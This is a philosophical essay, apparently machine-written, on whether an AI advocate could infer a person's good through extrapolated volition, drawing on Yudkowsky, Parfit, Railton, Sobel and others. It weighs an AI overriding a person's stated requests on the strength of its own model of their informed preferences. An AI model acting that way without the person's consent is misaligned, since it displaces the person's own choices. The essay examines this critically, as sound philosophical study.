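# Could an AI advocate know what is good for the person it represents?

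## What an idealised advocate is and what it would have to know

An idealised advocate is a proposed kind of AI that acts for one person and aims at that person's good. It would work out what the person would want with better information, better reasoning and more intelligence, and would act on that, whereas an ordinary assistant carries out the requests it receives. The proposal raises an old question in moral philosophy, about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and a practical question about whether an AI could reliably find the answer for a particular person.

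In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred choosing between two boxes, A and B, only one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and the sense in which he still wants box B his volition. Fred's request is a momentary preference, which is what a person chooses or asks for now, with present beliefs and moods. His wish for box B is an extrapolated preference, which is what he would want after specified corrections, in this case to one belief. An extrapolation procedure is the rule that says which corrections to make, in what order and how far. Fred's informed self is the hypothetical Fred that the procedure produces, who knows where the diamond is.

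Yudkowsky offers four descriptions of what goes wrong if a helper simply hands Fred box A. Fred would have been happier on opening B. He will predictably wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and only guessed that it was A. He would have chosen B had he known the facts. All four favour B, which is a large part of why the case feels easy, but in other cases they can favour different choices. Regret, for instance, is a poor guide when either choice would leave a person content. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines an evening on which he could go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and would regret neither. If the absence of regret showed that a choice was the better one, each evening would be better than the other.

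Fred's volition also doesn't settle what a helper should do. Yudkowsky's options include advising Fred to ask for B, opening both boxes so that he can look, quietly moving the diamond into A, and letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. All of these assume that the helper knows where the diamond is and that Fred wants it.

### Three corrections

Fred lacks one fact, and so does the friend in an example from a page on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. The friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator, not knowing there is none. The person fetching it brings lemonade instead, assuming the friend would have asked for that after seeing the shelves.

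A person who makes an error of reasoning already has the facts. For example, a shopper compares two phone contracts, reads the monthly charge and length of each, and takes the one with the lower charge without multiplying the two figures. She would change her mind if she spent five minutes working out the total costs.

More facts and more time would not make up for a lack of intelligence. For example, someone with a weak memory for melody hears a Bach fugue as a tangle of notes. If they could follow four melodies at once, they might want to spend every evening listening to fugues.

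Yudkowsky uses "thought faster" to cover both better reasoning and greater intelligence, and admits that this stretches the phrase. The two should be treated separately because they change the result by such different amounts. The friend and the shopper keep the minds they have, so anyone can tell them what they missed, and they will recognise the corrected preference as their own. Greater intelligence changes the mind that forms the preferences. It makes possible interests that the person cannot have now, for reasons they may be unable to follow. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain such a result to the present person.

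Yudkowsky's far case is another Fred, a hunter-gatherer from an invented island people, who has to say what code a safe and very powerful AI should run. This Fred needs whole disciplines he has never heard of, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. The education would take years. Yudkowsky thinks that different possible Freds would come out of it and would probably write different AIs, and he doubts that today's Fred would recognise any of them. Some wishes do carry over. Fred doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. Much of the change in Fred would come from learning facts. Enough new knowledge can therefore also change a person a great deal, so the ranking of the corrections is only a tendency.

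### The informed self in moral philosophy

Philosophers had used the same device for well over a century. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered identifying a man's future good with what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw, and could fully imagine, the consequences of every course open to him. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published 1971), John Rawls applied this to whole lives, so that a person's real good is the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection with full information. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the actual preferences people reveal in their choices and words from the informed preferences they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a drug that would do nothing for him.

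Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changed the question put to the informed self. He imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with flawless practical reasoning. He calls the result A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place.

An example from the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor crazy88 and a co-author shows why the change matters. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times. Their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, so copying that self's wants would give them bad guidance. Asking that self for advice avoids the problem. It also helps with the fugues, since an adviser with a superb ear need not tell a listener without one to go to the concert hall. Views like Railton's are called ideal adviser theories. They hold that a person's good is what their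 informed self would want their actual self to want.

The same LessWrong authors distinguish an idealised agent from an extrapolated one. An idealised agent has certain perfections, such as knowing every logical consequence of their beliefs, no matter how they acquired those perfections. An extrapolated agent is what the actual person would become through particular changes or experiences, and may still be far from perfect. A+, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, looks like an idealised agent, while Fred after his long education is an extrapolated one. The difference matters in practice for an AI, because a list of perfections gives it little information about which tastes and loyalties the perfected person would still have. An idealised advocate, despite its name, works by extrapolation. An AI could in principle model a series of changes step by step, but somebody has to choose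 the steps.

### Three theories of what makes a life go well

None of this yet shows that what an informed self would want is good for the person. Parfit sorts views about a person's good into three families:

- Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one.
- Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the life that best fulfils their desires.
- Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates for the good things include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent; his candidates for the bad include deception and the loss of liberty.

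An advocate that knew all of a person's extrapolated preferences would be close to knowing what is good for that person only if some desire-fulfilment theory were true. Even then, it would have to work out which of those preferences matter to the person's good, because some desires, however well informed, are not about the person's own life. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly hoping that the stranger will be cured. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears about it. It is implausible that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better.

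Adding up satisfied desires by their strength also causes problems. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you with an intense desire for another dose every morning, and then supplies the doses for life. On a simple sum of satisfied desires, this person has greatly benefited you. Parfit concludes that a desire theory does better to count only preferences about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. Considering their lives as a whole, most people would prefer never to have become addicted. An advocate that judged how well it served someone by adding up the requests it satisfied would make the same mistake as the simple sum.

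A more serious problem arises when a strange preference survives every correction. Parfit adapts Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass on lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could achieve important results in applied mathematics but still prefers to count. If informed desire determines what is good for him, counting could be the best life for him. A hedonist would ask whether it makes him happy. On most objective-list theories, he is missing out badly. An advocate could predict this man's informed preferences perfectly and still not know which of these views to act on.

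Sidgwick stated the informed-desire account but preferred a different one, on which a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were "in harmony with reason". Parfit reads this as a rejection of the first account and remarks that those who quote Sidgwick seldom notice it. Railton accepts the awkward result that some people may need rather unappetising things to flourish. He thinks critics do better to call such ends immoral or ugly than to insist that they could never be good for anyone. That seems a fair reply about the grass-counter, who harms nobody.

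A defender of informed desire might also say that real people, once informed, would never want anything so bizarre. Parfit finds this reply inadequate, because a theory of what is good for a person has to hold in imagined cases too. The reply is more useful for an advocate, which would serve actual people and wouldn't need to be right about imagined ones. But it depends on a factual claim about what actual people would want, and that claim needs support.

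### Making something good and showing that it is good

Two claims about extrapolated preference are easy to confuse. The first is that it constitutes a person's good, so that a thing is good for someone because their informed self would want it for them. The second is that it is evidence of their good, which consists in something else. Parfit shows that the two claims can agree in every case about what is good for people and still differ about why. Suppose that everyone who knew the facts would want exactly the things on the objective list. A desire theorist would say that deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while a list theorist would say that they do not want it because it is bad.

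David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defends the view that desires ground a person's good, rather than merely track it, against an argument by the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch argues that correcting people's desires before trusting them makes sense only if there is already a fact about their good for the desires to get right. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery, for example, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the right time were simply whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to repair.

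Sobel replies that people who want to find out which ice cream they like best may cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order. These precautions ensure that their liking is a response to the ice cream, without presupposing a correct favourite that exists apart from the liking. On Sobel's view, information likewise makes desires about larger things responses to what an option would really be like. The reply is convincing for flavours, but it is less clear that it extends to a career or a marriage, where getting to know the option may change the person judging it.

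Railton's position does not fit neatly on either side. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to want clear fluids. But Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would have that want.

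Which claim a designer relies on affects what the advocate has to get right. The LessWrong page makes the stronger claim, about right and wrong in general. It identifies what a person should do with the output of the extrapolation, which nobody can compute exactly. If a person's good has the same basis, an advocate that extrapolates correctly cannot be wrong about it, but the procedure must deliver a verdict in every case, because where it delivers none there is no fact to know. crazy88 and the co-author treat Yudkowsky's proposal, applied to one person, as a technique by which an AI could learn what is of value to that person with reasonable accuracy. If the extrapolation is only evidence, it can have gaps and occasional errors, but the designer needs a reason from outside the extrapolation to believe that informed preferences and a person's good go together.

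### Three conditions for reliable knowledge

On either claim, reliably knowing what is good for a person requires that the question has an answer, that the available evidence determines it, and that someone can tell whether the advocate has found it. The example of Fred and his boxes easily meets these conditions, because the diamond is in one box, Fred has said that he wants it, and anyone can open the box to check.

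Harder cases have an answer only if the extrapolation procedure settles on one. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally good for A, and such a tie would not be a problem. He is more worried that the question may have no definite answer. His tentative reply is that people have fairly definite views about how a small change in belief would change someone's desires, as with Lonnie and the milk, and that a long series of small changes might lead to A+. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". Informed versions of one person at different times may also give conflicting advice, an objection that crazy88 and the co-author take from Sobel's earlier work.

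There could be a fact about what is good for a person that the available evidence doesn't reveal. Harsanyi points out that informed preferences, unlike actual ones, are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. An advocate would have to infer them from the choices and words of someone who has never been fully informed. It could try giving the person the information and observing the result, but Railton warns that this may disturb the person's psychology and so change what the advocate was trying to measure. People have a similar difficulty in their own case. Rawls thought that they often do not know which plan of life is rational for them, and can sometimes only conjecture.

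Even if an advocate is right, people need some way to check it before they have good grounds for relying on it. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has a display on the back of the neck showing their volition. He also observes that one could apply the label "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that treats Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves, so the name of a procedure guarantees nothing. There is a rough check for Lonnie, whom Railton compares with Tad, a traveller in the same condition. Tad wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. It is hard to say who could check the advocate for the island Fred, who might not recognise his own informed self, or what they could check it against.

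## The case that a capable AI could work out what a person would want

A helper who knows where Fred's diamond is can do better for him than one who follows his request, and a capable AI would know much that the people it served did not. Yudkowsky builds his case on this advantage. An AI could take the way a particular person already makes decisions, correct the inputs, and see what the person would then decide. It wouldn't need a finished theory of the good life or a complete list of what people value.

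Yudkowsky explains why he wants a procedure by comparing the task with writing a chess program. An instruction to make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones that nobody will later regret, gives the program nothing to compute. The programmer can fix this by defining a good move as one that leads to a won position whatever the opponent replies. No practical computer can search the whole game, but the programmer now knows what a faster or cleverer search is approximating. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants extrapolated preference to define what an AI that helps people should approximate.

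### Replacing the person's beliefs

Someone reaches for a glass of what they take to be water, but the glass contains bleach. An accurate model of this person predicts that they will drink it, so an AI that simply acted on the predicted choice would hand them the bleach. Yudkowsky's procedure uses the same model differently:

1. Observe the person and build a model that predicts their decisions.
2. Within the model, separate what the person values for its own sake from what they believe about the world.
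3. Put the AI's beliefs in place of the person's.
4. Run the model again and see what it chooses.

Suppose Ann can drink from the glass on the table or walk to the tap. She values water from the glass at 10, water from the tap at 8 because of the walk, and drinking bleach at −1,000. She thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the glass holds bleach, while the AI, which has seen the bottle, puts the chance at 99%. The expected value of drinking from the glass is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With Ann's probabilities, that is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000), or 8.99. With the AI's, it is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−1,000), or −989.9.

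| Beliefs used | Chance of bleach | Value of the glass | Value of the tap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | 0.1% | 8.99 | 8 | Glass |
| The AI's | 99% | −989.9 | 8 | Tap |

Ann's values are the same in both rows, so it seems fair to call the tap her own choice. Her choice changes once the chance of bleach passes about 0.2%, so the AI would need only a mild suspicion to send her to the tap. It could also misjudge her values badly and still send her there, for example by thinking she minded drinking bleach only a hundredth as much as she does. A rough idea of someone's values is enough when a factual mistake is large, but a small error about their values could reverse the answer when the options are close, such as two jobs worth 8 and 9 to them.

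Yudkowsky thinks the first step is straightforward in principle, like playing perfect chess. He points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the evidence and favours simpler ones. No real computer can run it, but it shows that the task is well defined. The second step is harder. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach by mistake behaves the same way as someone who recognises the bleach and wants it, and formal results show that behaviour alone cannot rule out such explanations. We can dismiss the idea that someone wants bleach because we know so much about what people want to drink, but we know much less about why someone stays in a badly paid job.

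### When a value has to change

Replacing a person's beliefs does not remove a value that they would give up on reflection. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, from Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family. A long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time could change their mind.

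If this person wants revenge only because they think it will make their own family safe, the four steps are enough. Once the AI corrects their beliefs about feuds, they no longer have a reason to want revenge. But suppose they want the Capulets to suffer for its own sake, and value that at 50. They expect the feud to do them 10 units of harm, while the AI knows it will do 30. Revenge is then worth 20 to them instead of 40, so they still want it. They would give it up only if they valued the Capulets' suffering at less than 30, and the procedure doesn't change how much they value it.

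Yudkowsky therefore adds operations that extend the model's reasoning. The AI could run the person's decision process for longer, give it accurate knowledge of itself, and perhaps let it choose some changes to itself. Arbital calls the last two "reflectivity". Its example of self-knowledge is someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they do it out of kindness. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind.

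Another example in the 2004 paper shows what might justify such a change. Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, and he says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years. When it models Fred with less hatred, he is horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Fred already wants to be rid of his hatred, so this conclusion rests on more than the AI's own moral preference. If Fred were proud of his hatred, the AI would not have this reason to model him with less of it.

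The procedure should count a change of mind only if it comes from arguments that meet standards the person would endorse. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* notes that some rotating pattern of pixels might alter a person's views by disrupting their brain. Yudkowsky says that heroin would seem an excellent idea to him if he were addicted, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that predictable craving as a reason to supply the drug. The AI should judge life as an addict by his present values, even though he would judge it differently once addicted. This fits Parfit's verdict on addiction but is hard to reconcile with the revenge case, where the later view is supposed to take priority. The difference has to lie in how the person came to hold the later view, and the AI would need a rule for telling good ways of changing a person's mind from bad ones.

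A dispute from April 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which values would change. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), where CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, the LessWrong contributor habryka argues that much of a dictator's cruelty serves to keep him in power. He "would probably want a world of flourishing people" is the gist of the prediction for someone who no longer needed to hold on to power and had unlimited time to learn and reflect. One commenter replied that cruelty can become an end in itself. For example, a zealot who wants sinners in hell because God wills it might lose their faith and still feel that a just world has a hell in it. Both accounts are plausible, and neither side can point to anyone who has reflected for that long. Since people who have thought hard about the question disagree this much over one of the most closely observed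 men alive, an advocate would have to be much better than they are at predicting how a person's values would change.

Arbital would reply that this is what we should expect of a superior intelligence. Suppose you could find out how many grains of sand your brain would think were on a beach if it held everything a superintelligence knew and thought very fast. The answer would tell you something true about the beach. In the same way, Arbital holds, if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI tells you that after long thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right. The comparison explains how a person could be ignorant of their own considered view. It does less to show that the AI's report of that view would be reliable, because a patient person could check the sand count by another method, but nobody has an independent way to check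 what a person's considered view would be.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky did not expect every extrapolation to give a usable answer. He proposed three measures of this problem, called them ad hoc, and gave no formulas.

Spread is how much the results of extrapolating one person vary, or how unpredictable they are. His example is a person who has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The uncertainty might come from true physical randomness, from facts about the person that nobody knows, or from a calculation too large to finish. An advocate could learn more about the person and use better computers for the calculation, but it could not remove true randomness.

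Suppose an AI extrapolates what a lawyer named Maya would want if she were better informed, and does this 100 times, varying small accidents along the way. Of the 100 resulting Mayas, 97 say she should make peace with her brother and 3 say she shouldn't. On her career, 40 say she should stay in law, 30 say she should teach and 30 say she should move abroad. A simple measure of spread is the chance that two randomly chosen results disagree, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. This is 1 − (0.97² + 0.03²), or about 0.06, for the question about her brother and 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.66, for the question about her career. An advocate could therefore urge Maya with some confidence to make peace with her brother. If it told her that her informed self wanted her to stay in law, it would be reporting the most common answer, even though 60 of the 100 results disagree with it.

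Extrapolating further can increase or reduce spread, the uncertainty about what a person would want. Someone unsure what kind of person to become may therefore be unsure about millions of later choices. But Yudkowsky imagines a person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

Muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict each other. In Yudkowsky's example, you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Muddle differs from spread because your behaviour is perfectly predictable, yet neither outcome would please you. More computing power could help predict your complaint more exactly, but it would not resolve the contradiction.

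Distance covers both how firm the steps of the extrapolation were and how hard the result would be to explain. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. Fred's change of mind about Steve is at medium distance, though Yudkowsky suspects that people used to editing their own minds would call it short. At long distance, the person as they are now would find the answer incomprehensible, which is worse than finding it outrageous because an outraged person at least understands what they are rejecting.

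Yudkowsky thinks that human helpers should extrapolate only a short distance from what a person currently wants, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too inclined to interfere for someone's own good. Neither reason automatically applies to an AI, which might predict far better and need not share that inclination. An AI might therefore be able to extrapolate further, but this doesn't show that it would be safe, since the AI could have bad tendencies of its own. Yudkowsky says only that different precautions apply.

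### Why a distant self can forbid more than it can command

As a precaution, Yudkowsky gives a distant informed self more power to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. As distance, spread and muddle grow, demands to do something should lose force much faster than demands not to do something.

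The reasoning depends on how much each kind of instruction rules out. If a person has 1,000 possible futures, a veto on one of them leaves 999, so the person loses very little if the veto was a mistake. A command to bring about one future rules out the other 999, so a mistaken command could be a disaster. It therefore makes sense to ask for much better evidence before obeying a command than before obeying a veto.

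This rule seems sensible for an advocate in many cases. If it were 80% sure that Maya would one day treasure her grandmother's letters, it could ask her not to burn them, since she could still burn them later. But forbidding an operation may leave a patient in pain for years, and forbidding a divorce may do the same to a spouse. The rule works when the veto restricts only a small part of the person's future and keeps the choice open. An advocate that applied it to every veto would mostly keep the person doing whatever they were already doing.

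By the time Yudkowsky finished the paper, he had come to see these rules as optional features of a pleasant world to live in, which need not be part of an AI's starting instructions. He worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. That worry gives much less reason to drop the rule from an advocate for one person, because that person could change its settings or stop using it.

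His other safeguard was that the AI should stop when the result is too chaotic, meaning too much spread and muddle combined. A young AI of this kind "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely, because there is nothing to gain from forcing an answer out of a method the AI has found inadequate. Arbital warns against trying again too often. If a team tried a dozen definitions of extrapolated volition until one gave acceptable results, it would probably settle on the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden.

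An AI that stops can still help the person. Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of an extrapolated person that are coherent, not that the whole person will be. Where a person could settle on several different outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable routes to them open. An advocate for Maya would help her make peace with her brother and leave decisions about her career to her. This makes the case more plausible, because the AI no longer has to know everything about a person's good. It does have to recognise the questions it can't answer, and a poor model might produce results with little spread only because it left out whatever would have made them vary.

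### Why Yudkowsky did not start with individuals

Yudkowsky proposed a single AI that would serve everybody by extrapolating what all living people would want and acting where those wishes agree. He thought that giving each person an AI that followed that person's volition alone might be a good final arrangement. He rejected it as a starting point because the separate volitions would have no way to rewrite the rules governing how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. If the AI started with humanity's combined volition, that volition could still decide to switch to individual ones later.

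Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an individual, and whether that includes infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. Yudkowsky suspects that their volitions, taken on their own, might be too simple to want what the rest of us would call rescue. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should grow into an ordinary adult; that goal comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that gave the infant more knowledge and intelligence while respecting only its present psychology might produce a brilliant, very strange creature that still had an infant's concerns. Yudkowsky compares this to following a philosophy off a cliff, although he allows that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it.

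The one-way hatch argument is about who sets permanent rules for the world. It gives no reason to think that an ordinary adult's informed preferences are unknowable, and an advocate that operated under laws people could amend would leave the hatch open. The argument about infants is more damaging, because even a very capable advocate can't extrapolate a wish from a mind that contains no basis for one. It could instead use what the parents want for the child, or what a person with Alzheimer's wanted ten years ago. Either might be kind, but the designer's reasons for choosing it would not come from the person's present mind.

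Arbital includes very young children in the collective extrapolation, partly because it would be unfair to ignore powerless people who will live in the future. This gives the children a share in the result, but it doesn't explain how to extrapolate what they would want.

Serving everyone at once also makes prediction easier. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on a proposition. The AI could know this while knowing very little about any one person. Suppose each person independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. In a group of 3,000, the share who agree will fall between 78% and 82% more than 99% of the time. For a single member of the group, the best available guess is that they agree, which will be wrong one time in five. An advocate represents only one person, so its errors can't average out across a group.

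Yudkowsky also saw an ethical limit on how accurately an AI should model a person. A detailed enough model of someone's mind might itself be a conscious person, created merely to answer a question. Forbidding such models may limit how well an AI can predict any individual, but he thought the volition of humanity might still be predictable without them.

### What he concedes

The four-step procedure treats a person as a set of beliefs and values. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of a human being would be a "highly messy structure" and would not simply yield coherent values. It may not be enough to make a few precise changes and predict the result, or to suppose that the person knows everything.

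One reason people's choices can be inconsistent is that they judge many outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose Ben can live in a flat near his work or in a larger one far away. The short journey is worth 10 to him and the extra space is worth 8, but he counts every loss double. If he lives in the large flat, moving would gain him 10 and lose him 16, so he stays. If he lives in the near flat, moving would gain him 8 and lose him 20, so he stays again. A good model predicts both choices, but we can't tell from them which flat Ben prefers.

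Yudkowsky says that the AI must "somehow" turn these judgements into a consistent valuation of outcomes. If it drops the doubling, the near flat wins by 10 to 8. He would then apply the corrected values to an accurate model of Ben, to account for how Ben will feel after moving. This is a reasonable plan if the doubling is a distortion that fades within weeks. If Ben would miss the space for years, the doubling looks more like part of what is good or bad for him. The AI has to decide which of these is true before it can correct his values. Yudkowsky also admits that he has no good idea how a model could judge experiences such as Ben's disappointment without having experiences itself.

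Some people's preferences run in a circle. Arbital describes someone who picks onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because the value of onions would have to be greater than itself. According to Arbital, one can obviously still help such a person. One could offer all three toppings at once and see which they take, work out which they would enjoy most, or make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous and let them choose. One could also predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular, and fall back on the other methods if the answer depended on how one explained the circularity.

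Any of these methods is fine for choosing a pizza topping, but they measure different things. Seeing which topping the person takes fits a desire theory of their good, while working out which they would enjoy most fits a hedonistic one. If the methods disagree about something important, such as whether to have children, the AI would need a reason to prefer one of them, and the model of the person might not contain that reason.

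Yudkowsky still holds the ideal, though he has become much more pessimistic about anyone achieving it soon. Arbital presents coherent extrapolated volition as the best use of a superintelligence that could be aligned with any target, however complicated. It recommends giving the first such AI a limited task and leaving extrapolation for a later one. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) says that building an AI to pursue humanity's extrapolated volition is far out of reach on a first try. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still offer the idea as their answer to whose values a superintelligence should serve. They recommend basing it on all living humans, but regard debating it now as a distraction from stopping the development of superintelligence.

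Most of this pessimism concerns building a superintelligence that acts on its own across the world, and mistakes in building an advocate that only advised one person would be far less dangerous. But two points in *AGI Ruin* also apply to the advocate. First, human judgements contain systematic errors, so the model that best predicts what people say they want will reproduce those errors. Second, an AI's mistaken values aren't corrected by experience in the way its mistaken predictions are. If an AI expects Ann to drink and she walks away, it learns that its model was wrong. But suppose it thinks a person wants revenge on the Capulets because they falsely believe their family is in danger, when the real reason is hatred. The AI could go on predicting every threat correctly, and would discover its mistake only when it explained that the family was safe and the person still wanted revenge.

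## The objection that a person has many informed selves

The procedure described so far corrects a person's beliefs and reasoning, then works out what the corrected person would choose. It assumes that there is only one corrected person, or at least that the different versions vary mostly by accident. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that this assumption is mistaken, and that an account of well-being based on fully informed preferences is therefore "unworkable". Sobel later defended the correction of desires against Enoch's argument about the watch. In that later article, he still lists his earlier objections among the serious criticisms of informed-desire accounts, although he thinks those accounts remain the most plausible available.

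Sobel was attacking a definition of a person's good, whereas crazy88 and the co-author, who set out his four objections and applied them to AI, treat extrapolation only as evidence of what that good is. A watch that loses a minute a week is a good way to tell the time, even though it would be absurd to define the time by it. An advocate that treats extrapolation as evidence can allow for small or random errors, but an error that always points the same way will mislead it until someone notices.

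### Advice that changes over time

Sobel's first objection is that people's outlooks would still change as they age even if they were fully informed. Suppose Maya, the lawyer, is 35. Her informed self at 35 cares a lot about achievement and tells her to work towards a partnership in her firm. Her informed self at 60 has the same facts but cares more about friendship, and tells her to turn the partnership down.

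The three obvious responses each face a difficulty, according to crazy88 and the co-author. Choosing one age as authoritative seems arbitrary. Combining the ratings from different ages requires an exchange rate between them. If Maya at 35 rates the partnership at 8 and Maya at 60 rates it at 3, we don't know that a point means the same to both, just as we wouldn't know if the ratings came from two different people. The third response, that all the informed selves would agree, is a factual claim that needs its own defence and doesn't look likely.

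This objection is much weaker if extrapolation is only evidence of what is good for a person, not the definition of it. Maya's informed selves will probably agree about many things, such as whether she should treat her high blood pressure. Where they disagree, an advocate can tell her so and explain why. A definition would also have to imply either that one option is better for her or that neither is. Perhaps neither is, since two careers can be good in such different ways that no ranking of them is correct.

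Yudkowsky replied to the article on LessWrong that his original proposal had already accounted for this by considering a spread of possible results. In his view, a person can't have too many voices, and the only limit is how many an AI's computers can handle. But more computing power would only let an AI consider more of Maya's selves, not help it decide between two that will always disagree.

### Judging a life by living it

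Sobel's next two objections rest on the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. His example is the first kiss. To know which of your possible first kisses would be best, you would have to experience each of them as a first kiss, which you can do only once.

The same problem affects whole lives. Someone who has spent twenty years trading shares may find life in a monastery a relief or a torment, but will not experience it as an 18-year-old novice would. An informed self who lived the available lives one after another would therefore become a different judge depending on the order, and just ten lives can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

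Sobel considers a device that might solve this: the informed self lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next, and so on, then recovers all the memories together at the end. His second objection is that remembering a life may be very different from living it. An informed self who remembers being a monk also remembers being a trader, and perhaps many other lives. The monk's contentment may now seem like dullness, and the informed self can no longer take up the monk's point of view to check.

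His third objection is that the process might drive the judge mad. One could require a sane judge, but crazy88 and the co-author suggest that anyone similar enough to Maya to speak for her might go mad, and then nobody could meet the requirement.

The threat of madness is the easier problem for an advocate to avoid, because the advocate need not put anybody through the process. Yudkowsky answers that a model with one consistent set of values could survey all the possible lives without forgetting anything, so it would need no memory-wiping. He concedes that the other problem is much harder, and responds by questioning whether the person who has lived a life is always the right judge of it.

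In his heroin example, an addicted Yudkowsky would have experienced both addiction and sobriety, so a rule that favours the most experienced judge would let the addict decide. Yudkowsky instead wants the AI to judge by his present values, which include his opinion about which new desires it would be good for him to acquire and satisfy. A good advocate would care about his future selves without simply adopting whatever they wanted most strongly.

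The example is a convincing counterexample to the rule that experience always improves a judge. But it doesn't show that a judge can do without experience, and Yudkowsky says that he has only moved the difficulty into building such a model. Still, plenty of comparisons need no special experience. Nobody has to live through a famine to know that it would be worse than a quiet life with enough to eat. Sobel's claims are a problem for an advocate only when a person is choosing between lives that one has to live to judge.

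The philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive vivid exposure to all the relevant facts and logic. In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, David Velleman (1988) objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that a person may respond differently depending on the representation. This difficulty arises even with facts that anyone can put into words. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 out of 100 die. If the patient would accept the operation after the first statement and refuse it after the second, two informed versions of the patient disagree about the operation despite knowing the same facts.

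An advocate could test for this by giving its model of the patient the facts in fifty different forms and counting the answers. If the model predicts that the patient would accept in 48 of them, the wording hardly matters. If it predicts acceptance in 25, the patient has no settled preference for the advocate to report. So Velleman's point is a serious objection to a definition that relies on the one thing an informed person would want, but for an advocate it is mostly another source of variation that it can measure.

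### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that many of life's biggest decisions involve experiences that people can't judge in advance. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) begins with a one-time offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. A friend who has accepted says he is sure you will be happy, but that you have to become a vampire to understand why. You can't tell whether he has learned something important or the change has altered his desires so that he would approve of it whatever it was like.

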